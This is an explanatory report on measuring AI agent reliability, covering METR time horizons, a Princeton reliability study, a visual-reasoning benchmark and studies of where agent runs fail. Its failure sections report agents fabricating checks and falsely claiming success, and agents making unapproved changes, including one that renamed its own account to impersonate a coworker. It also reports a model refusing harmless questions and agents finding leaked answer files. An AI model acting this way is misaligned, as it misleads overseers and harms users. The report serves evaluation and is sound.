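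Such errors tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. When task times are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, and the strongest models' horizons depend heavily on the longest tasks. METR suggests that correcting for this might lower leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect and raises the time horizons. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if three people finish a task in four hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the task counts as four hours long, though it probably takes a typical person longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical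 difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. However, METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. Their shorter times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, which could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

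METR considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than any of these corrections. When it left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks where the model did exceptionally well, though METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. If a few tasks can change the result this much within METR's own suite, a deployer's tasks could easily give a very different result.

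### Using a time horizon to judge fitness

Suppose the online shop from earlier receives a thousand refund requests a day, each of which takes an employee five minutes, and is considering an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. With a constant hazard, the agent would mishandle about 0.14% of refunds, or between one and two a day. With k = 0.6, it would mishandle 1.7%, or 17 a day. Both error rates are compatible with the same 50% horizon, but the difference would matter a lot to the shop. Neither estimate takes into account that refunds are not software tasks, or that the agent has to apply a returns policy to customers who may be lying.

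The shop can settle the question more easily by testing the agent on the shop's own refunds. If the agent handled 299 representative cases without an error, that would rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, regardless of the shape of METR's curve. People would have to decide the correct outcome of each case, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes a case.

A software company that wants to delegate week-long projects can't do this so easily. It would need 299 varied projects, each with a reliable way to judge the result, and having people do the same projects for comparison would take nearly six years of one person's work. For projects of that length, a time horizon helps the company decide which agents to try and how much failure to expect. An agent with a horizon of a working week can be expected to fail about half of such projects even if they resemble METR's, so the company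 has to plan for someone to check the work and redo what failed.

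## Repeating and disturbing the test: Princeton's reliability study

An agent with a 90% success rate may have a 90% chance of completing any task it receives, or it may always complete the same nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed measures that distinguish between these cases. The Princeton researchers posted the study in February and revised it for the machine-learning conference ICML. They ran each task several times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

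### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A tester works these out for each task and then averages over the tasks. For five attempts, the two agents compare as follows:

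| | 90% chance on every task | Always solves the same 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |

Either agent would mishandle about a tenth of the refund requests at the shop from earlier. With the agent that always fails the same tasks, the shop can find out which requests those are, such as refunds for orders paid partly with a gift voucher, and give them to employees. It can't do this with the other agent, which might mishandle any request.

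The shop can tell which kind of agent it has by running each request twice. On 200 old complaints, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed once and fail once on about 36, while the other kind would never have such mixed results.

pass@k is a useful measure when software can check several attempts and keep a good one, as it can with code that has automatic tests. A refund agent gets no such second chance, because the money leaves on the first attempt. pass^k is more relevant there, particularly if two customers with the same broken lamp should get the same answer.

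### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how much a system's behaviour varies, how it copes with disturbances, whether it warns of failure and how much damage a failure does. The standard engineering definition of reliability requires a known mix of tasks and an agreed meaning of failure. The researchers argue that neither exists yet for agents, so they measure behaviour directly, using twelve metrics in four dimensions. The table gives one formula for each dimension.

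| Dimension | Question | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
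| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation) |

A task scores 1 for consistency if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that scores 80% with the original instructions and 68% with reworded ones gets 0.85 for robustness, which is 68% divided by 80%. For safety, a violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity.

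The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### The benchmarks and the protocol

The researchers chose two benchmarks that differ in how much freedom they give the agent. One is GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, from which they used 165 questions. To find one short answer, an agent may have to search the web, read a spreadsheet and run code. The grader then compares that answer with the correct one. People typically get over 90% of the questions right.

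*τ-bench* simulates customer service. In its airline part, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or get a refund. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and edits database records, and must follow the airline's policy. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The original set has 50 airline tasks, but the study's main results use only 26 because the other 24 contain errors.

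The study covers 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in spring 2026. Under the protocol, each agent does every task five times. The researchers then disturb the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o rewrites each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- Software interrupts tool calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors, each call having a 20% chance of a fault.
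- The tools return the same information in a different format, with "14:00:00" becoming "2:00 PM", for instance.

After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checks the run records for broken rules.

Where possible, the researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Agents still varied from run to run, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the servers' calculations. They might vary more at higher temperatures.

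### What changed in two years

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. According to their online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, Claude 3 Haiku completed an average of 16.7% of tasks across both benchmarks and had an overall reliability score of 0.69. GPT-5.5 completed 71.1% and had a reliability score of 0.84.

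The gains were larger on the airline tasks than on GAIA. The table uses the dashboard's airline pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The two rows that count tasks are calculated from the published scores, which are consistent with three runs of each task rather than the five in the protocol.

| 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
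|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks solved in every run | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The number of tasks solved in every run was about 50% higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.5's consistency score was only slightly higher. The formula counts a task that an agent always fails as perfectly consistent, and GPT-5.2 always failed seven or eight tasks. Most of the improvement came from tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed and GPT-5.5 always solved, which doesn't affect the consistency score. Someone choosing an agent for those tasks would care much more about the number solved every time than about the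 consistency score.

The same feature of the formula raises the consistency scores of weak agents. On the dashboard's GAIA page, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 12.9% and a consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5 has 62.8% and 0.60. An agent that fails 87% of its runs can't score below 0.55 for consistency, however erratic it is, because most of its results are failures and so match each other. At GPT-5.5's accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.07. Rabanser and colleagues also report that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Small models may also score well partly because they fail more often.

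GPT-5.5's inconsistency on GAIA is still a problem. A score of 0.60 means that two runs of the same question produced one right answer and one wrong answer at least a quarter of the time. In the study, agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely, especially on GAIA. A deployer can't easily budget for such an agent or check its work against a standard procedure.

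The first version of the study contained a mistake in the consistency formula, which four outside readers noticed. The formula scored a task zero unless all its runs had the same result, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. The incorrect scores are still useful because they equal the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. The dashboard's March scores for the 26 airline tasks therefore show that each of the 13 agents then listed got the same result in all five runs on between 8 and 20 tasks.

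### Reworded instructions and broken tools

Rewording the instructions affected agents more than faulty tools did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all of them kept at least 91% when the data format changed. With reworded instructions, they kept between 66% and 100%. The agent with the highest overall reliability score on GAIA kept only 77%, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. On the airline tasks, most recent models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead an agent to start a different web search.

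Some of the loss may come from the rewording itself. In the paper's example, a formal question about census data becomes "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". GPT-4o had instructions to keep all the information, but the clean-up described in the paper removed only formatting marks and very short rewrites. If a rewrite dropped a detail about how to present the answer, GAIA's strict grader would have marked an answer wrong even if its facts were right.

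The fault test was much milder than its 20% rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the time. The agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls, and it would see none in more than 80% of ten-call runs. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how an agent copes when its tools fail often.

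A deployer who repeats the rewording test should also run the original instructions twice. Suppose a shop rewords 200 complaints and the agent's result changes on 40 of them. If 36 results also change when the wording stays the same, nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to wording is ordinary variation between runs. The shop should also count changes in both directions. If ten complaints go from pass to fail and ten others go from fail to pass, the agent keeps a perfect robustness score because its accuracy is unchanged.

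### Knowing when an answer is wrong

An agent that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could pass those cases to a person. Two properties of its confidence ratings matter here. *Calibration* is how well the ratings match the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The study measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score about 0.5.

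An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without separating its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and rates its confidence at 70% on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Another agent with the same success rate gives 95% to all its successes and 30% to all its failures. Its calibration is slightly worse, at 0.875, because none of the tasks rated 30% succeeded. But its ratings are far more useful, since checking every answer rated below 50% would catch every error. The predictability formula accounts for both properties, and gives the first agent 0.79 and the second 0.97.

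Calibration improved considerably over the two years, from Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.33 on the airline tasks to GPT-5.5's 0.89. Haiku's score reflects extreme overconfidence. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its stated confidence averaged about 88%, while it completed 20.5% of the tasks.

Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy of all 15 agents, at 80.0%, but its discrimination was 0.54, tied for the lowest and barely better than chance. A deployer who sent its least confident answers to employees would catch hardly more errors than one who sent answers at random. Deployers should compare an agent's confidence ratings with the results of past cases before relying on them.

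### Wrong charges and refunds

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked whether agents had changed bookings without authorisation, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let a customer persuade them to break the policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. τ-bench's own grading misses some of these violations, because the database can end up correct even if the agent never verified the customer's identity.

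GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its runs, with an average severity of 0.6. A medium violation counts as 0.5, so at least one violation must have been severe. The model's safety score was still 0.96, so a deployer also has to look at the individual violations. The percentages are rough because they come from a few dozen runs judged by a language model.

The researchers mention similar real incidents, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that their metrics would have exposed such weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they didn't test those agents.

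### Errors in the tests

Cuadron and colleagues reported in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench were flawed. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight it wasn't allowed to cancel. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

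Removing these tasks raised accuracy substantially. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones, so it passed only about 34% of the flawed ones. Its calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81. If an agent correctly and confidently refuses to cancel a flight, a wrong answer key makes it look both incompetent and overconfident.

Predictability and safety improved for nearly all the agents, but consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. A likely reason is that when an answer key is wrong, a competent agent is often marked as failing every time, which counts as perfect consistency. Repeating a test therefore doesn't reveal wrong answer keys. When an agent fails a task in every run, the tester should read the task and its answer key before concluding that the agent can't do it.

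GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. The researchers found that the agent could access a file containing the correct answer to each question. Some agents also went to websites that hosted a copy of the benchmark. Other faults made the test too hard. For example, a missing software component caused the agent to fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, had a similar leak, because one scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

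With only 26 tasks left, the airline results are also imprecise. Each task accounts for nearly four percentage points, and at 80% accuracy, the margin of error for airline tasks in general is about 15 points either way. More runs of the same tasks would hardly reduce that margin.

### Is reliability just another word for capability?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss two objections. One is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from this on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in different ways, as the two 90% agents do.

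This reply justifies measuring reliability, but it doesn't show that capability and reliability develop independently. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the share of airline tasks solved in every run rose from about half to about 70%, mainly because the newer model could solve more of them. The researchers' claim of small gains is true of their own score, which is meant to exclude the effect of accuracy.

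The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same path may cope badly with an unexpected obstacle. The researchers reply that deployers can weight each dimension to suit their purpose, or leave it out. A refund agent may reasonably ask its questions in a different order each time, as long as it reaches the same decision.

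The Princeton researchers also argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how independently it works. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be a useful assistant if a person checks everything it produces, but not if its output takes effect immediately. They recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use.

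### Humanity's First Exam

The newest models in the Princeton study are from spring 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, provides evidence on newer ones. It tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered each question in a single reply without tools, so the results are about models rather than agents.

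The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. To estimate pass^4, the researchers calculated what share of all possible groups of four answers were entirely correct. With c correct answers out of n, this is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

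where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. A model that gets five out of six right has C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%, even though its success rate on a single attempt is 83%.

For their strictest score, the researchers multiplied the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family. This gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. These are the averages for four of the models:

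| Model | One attempt | One question, four times | Four related questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Repeating the same question hardly lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score. If each attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all four would have been right only 91.5% of the time. Its errors were concentrated on particular questions, like those of the agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks. The strictest score is lower mainly because a family contains four different questions, and always getting one of them wrong is enough to fail the family. GPT-6 Luna's answers, however, varied a great deal from one attempt to the next. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall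 in the strictest score to questions that a model got wrong all six times and half to questions it got right only some of the time.

These results partly support the view that more capable models are more reliable. The models rank in almost the same order on single attempts as on the strictest score. But small differences compound over repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score. Some of that gap came from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing to answer harmless questions. Counting its refusals as correct would have raised its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

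The failure rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed any that fewer than three out of four people solved. Nobody asked them to answer the same question four times or to try the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

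The variants were not always equally difficult for the models. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. If an agent fails a reworded test, the deployer should check whether the new version is harder before attributing the failure to sensitivity to wording.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging position or direction or miscounting objects. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strictest measure fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. A shop that wants its refund agent to judge photographs of broken lamps should test that subtask separately, with several photographs of the same damage and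 several runs on each.

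## Where a run goes wrong: studies of agents' step-by-step records

Repeated tests show how often an agent fails and on which tasks. To fix the agent, a deployer also needs to know which step went wrong, and the final answer rarely shows that. Someone has to read the trajectory, find where the error first occurred and check whether the agent corrected it.

### Labelling the steps

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, as when the agent opens a valid web address but the page is missing. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

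Take the earlier customer who bought the same lamp twice. She wants a refund on the newer one, and the agent's steps might get these labels:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent searches for the order number the customer gave, which she mistyped, and finds nothing | 0 |
| It searches by her name and picks the older of two lamp orders | −1 |
| It confirms her identity | +1 |
| It applies the returns policy to the older order and finds that the return period has expired | −1 |
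| It refuses the refund | −1 |

The agent applied the policy correctly, but that step still gets −1 because the agent used the wrong order. All three −1 labels come from one mistake.

An error matters to the diagnosis if its effects last until the run fails. If the agent had noticed the newer order and switched to it, that would have repaired the wrong lookup, and any later failure would need another explanation.

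Researchers define the decisive error in different ways, which can lead to different fixes. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest error that led to the failure. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, a tool that looks for the first step from which the run cannot recover. It turns tool specifications and company policies into rules that software can check, then logs the evidence for each violation. If the shop's agent had refunded the price of the older lamp, the first error would have been in the lookup, but the payment would have been the step that was hard to undo. The shop would want to fix the lookup and might also require approval before the payment.

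### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task, including 88 from Who&When, a public collection of failures on research questions. Of the Who&When runs, 29 used Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles.

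Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and completed a 38-field form. The form covered where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, whether any agent noticed it, and which safeguards could have caught it. Claude had to cite a specific step or line for each event so that a reader could check it.

The researchers have not yet measured how often people would agree with Claude's answers, but people had already marked the decisive step in each Who&When run, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step people had marked only acted on it.

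Errors tended to occur early. In the Who&When runs, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it had never looked up or claimed a check it had never made. In 11%, an agent misread or overlooked a result. Causes of the rest included faulty tools, poor hand-overs between agents and flawed instructions.

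The mix of failures depended heavily on the system. Fabrications started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures. A fifth of the CaptainAgent runs went wrong at the very beginning, mostly because the manager garbled the task or gave its team a different one. A deployer therefore can't assume that another system's most common failure will be the most common in its own.

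In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, and Claude recorded only errors whose effects reached the failure. If an agent noticed its mistake, repaired it and completed the task, the run could not appear in the sample. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often agents repair errors in general. The study also doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence in successful runs.

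Claude also judged which safeguards would have detected the error and been able to act on it:

| Safeguard | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| Goals, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real system before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
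| Human review | 33% |

Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with these safeguards, so the percentages are estimates of what might have helped, though they are still useful for choosing what to try. Recording the source of each fact was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard, mainly because it would block fabrications. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

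One of the study's findings came from a software scan of all 184 runs in Who&When and didn't depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those failures, usually the web-browsing agent. A deployer who trusted the labels would have tried to improve the wrong component, so it helps to count crashes separately before looking for an agent's mistakes.

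### Six common failure modes

The name of a failure mode usually describes the symptom rather than the cause. In 44 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent wrongly verified something. The underlying error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a garbled hand-over in six, a misread result in four and faulty instructions in two. Each needs a different fix. The names are still convenient for sorting failed runs before looking for causes.

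Several of the clearest examples come from ThinkingBox, a test of agents in simulated companies that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. In one run, an agent **misread a tool's output**. A bank employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for permission to make changes. When the agent tried to grant it, the tool returned an error message that he already had access to the program. The message referred to his read-only access, which the agent should have removed before granting the new level. Instead, the agent told him that it had updated his access. The published record omits the model's hidden reasoning, so it is unclear whether the agent misunderstood the error or ignored it.

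An agent may also **lose track of a constraint**. A car insurance customer asked for more time to pay, and company policy allowed her two such arrangements in 12 months. The agent's tool calls all worked, but after looking up her history and writing in the support ticket that she had already had two, it granted a third. In another task, a traveller wanted to change a hotel suite to a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval. According to Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts.

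An agent can **stop too soon** even when the customer seems satisfied. In one case, a shop's customer asked about a ticket for a parcel that the carrier had marked as delivered but that had never arrived. The agent searched for the ticket by email address and found nothing, because the system files tickets under account numbers. It recovered by searching with the account number, then told the customer that the ticket was still open. She replied, "Thanks, that solves it", and the agent ended the conversation. But it never put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, which company policy required and which was the only change the task called for.

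An **early wrong assumption** can ruin the rest of a run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and assumed Alex had received it. It spent the remaining 81 of its 98 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

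Those 81 turns are also an extreme case of **repeating an action that isn't working**. A limit on identical actions would have ended the run sooner, but it would not have corrected the assumption. Magentic-One's orchestrator can detect loops and order a new plan. In the failed runs, the new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. When a deployer's software detects a loop, it should therefore make the agent recheck its assumptions as well as its plan.

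Finally, an agent may **falsely report success**. In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. In a separate analysis of agents for IT work, IBM and UC Berkeley found that wrongly verifying the result was the strongest predictor of failure. They recommend requiring evidence from a tool before an agent can finish.

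*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), based on a manual reading of 900 runs, adds two failure modes to these six: agents guess when they could have used a tool, or they reason correctly but give the wrong output.

### How often agents repair their errors

To measure repair, researchers have to include successful runs. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before developing a method to train it to recover. They used two benchmarks. BFCL-v3 tests requests to simulated software over several turns, and τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench, the customer-service test in the Princeton study. GPT-5.6 Terra marked the wrong steps in each run and judged whether the agent later repaired them. The researchers repeated this three times and averaged the results:

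| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Wrong steps that the agent later repaired | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |

The agent repaired a similar share of wrong steps on both benchmarks. Complete repairs were much rarer on τ²-bench, probably because its runs contained more errors and a complete repair requires fixing every one. The chance of a complete repair falls with each additional error, just as the chance of an error-free run falls with each additional step. If a run contains two errors and the agent has an independent 17.5% chance of repairing each, it repairs both only about 3% of the time.

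The last row covers only the runs that contained errors. Out of 100 runs on BFCL-v3, about 21 had no errors, 14 had errors that the agent fully repaired, and 65 had at least one unrepaired error. On τ²-bench, the corresponding numbers were 4, 3 and 93.

However, an unrepaired error did not always mean failure. In Li and Cai's main experiment, the same model passed 34% of the τ²-bench tasks before any extra training. If those runs were similar to the ones GPT-5.6 Terra judged, at most about 7% were free of unrepaired errors, so at least 26% passed despite having one. Either many of the errors were harmless, or GPT-5.6 Terra marked some acceptable steps as wrong. On BFCL-v3, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 7%. A deployer should therefore not treat the rate of unrepaired errors as a failure rate.

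The researchers also describe a successful repair. A user asked for a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent requested the conversion to US dollars and set the limit in the same turn, so it entered 20,000 before it had the result. The tool accepted this without an error message. When the agent reviewed the two results, it noticed that the limit should have been $2,857.14 and corrected it.

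ReflectPO trains a model by restarting its failed runs partway through, giving it a hint and rewarding it for doing better. This increased the share of complete repairs by only 2.7 percentage points compared with another training method.

Stronger models do better, but ThinkingBox shows that they still have trouble recovering from problems. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs even though its tools returned an average of 1.7 errors per run. It probably coped with many of these errors, since each failed run would have contained about five if they had all occurred in failed runs. But 96% of its failed runs, or about a third of all its runs, contained a tool error, an unmet requirement or an unsuccessful search from which it did not recover. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 97% of failed runs, or 40% of all runs.

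Li and colleagues assigned a failed run to this category whenever they found such an unrecovered problem, even if the agent had also made other mistakes, so the problem may not have caused every one of those failures. The measurements also differ from those for Qwen3-8B, where the judge looked for wrong steps of any kind. The 79% and 96% error rates come from one small model on two benchmarks, and a deployer should not apply them to a frontier model.

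### Silent failures and the final state

A *silent failure* is a run that looks successful, or that the agent reports as successful, but leaves the task undone or done incorrectly. The quiet-room request is one example. Such failures can't be reliably detected from the conversation or the list of tool calls, so ThinkingBox checks the database after each run.

ThinkingBox contains 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the simulated company's records. A language model plays the customer or employee and reveals certain facts only if the agent asks. The agent can change the records only through the task's tools. At the end, software compares the whole database with the expected final state, so the run fails if the agent misses a required change or makes an extra one. The order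 of the tool calls doesn't matter. In 30 tasks, a model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message, such as whether it warned that the hotel could not guarantee a quiet room.

Each model attempted every task 20 times. For 12 of the models, Li and colleagues counted how many failed runs would have passed a weaker check:

| Weaker check | Share of failed runs that would have passed |
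|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final message and asked no question | 84.9% |
| It also used at least one tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| In addition, the last tool result contained no error message | 67.2% |

The last row covers 53,697 runs, or 44% of all 121,680. Even if every successful run also met all three conditions, 56% of the runs that looked finished would have been failures. These 12 models passed only 34% of their runs on average, and a stronger model would have fewer silent failures. The researchers do not report the share for each model.

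In the database comparison, 78% of the failed runs had a wrong value in a record, 43% had a change that the agent shouldn't have made, and 25% were missing a required change. A run could have more than one of these faults.

Repeating each task 20 times separates consistent failures from occasional ones:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
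|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but they differ much like the two 90% agents in the previous section. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on the 147 tasks it never passed, while Kimi-K3 passed 408 tasks on some attempts but not others. Microsoft later ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks. It averaged 67.2%, but the number of tasks it passed on every attempt was the same as for Claude Opus 5.

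A final-state check also has gaps. In 477 of the 507 tasks, an agent passes if the database is right, even if its last message to the customer is false. Li and colleagues included only tasks with one acceptable final state, leaving out cases with several defensible outcomes, which are common in real work. Failures vary in seriousness. After Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B with the final-state check as its reward, the model left the hotel booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts, but one attempt failed because a tag was missing from a record.

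The simulated customers may also have caused some failures. Language models reviewed 19,390 of their replies and flagged 6% as containing claims with no basis in the task. People who checked a sample confirmed noticeably fewer, so the true figure may be lower.

The refund shop could use this method for its old complaints, because it knows how each one should have ended. It doesn't know the right outcome of a live request in advance, but it can still check conditions that should hold after every run. If the agent tells a customer that she will get her money back, there should be exactly one matching payment of no more than the price she paid, and no other order should have changed. These checks would catch a refund that the agent promised but never sent, though not one that broke the shop's policy.

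### How well models judge individual steps
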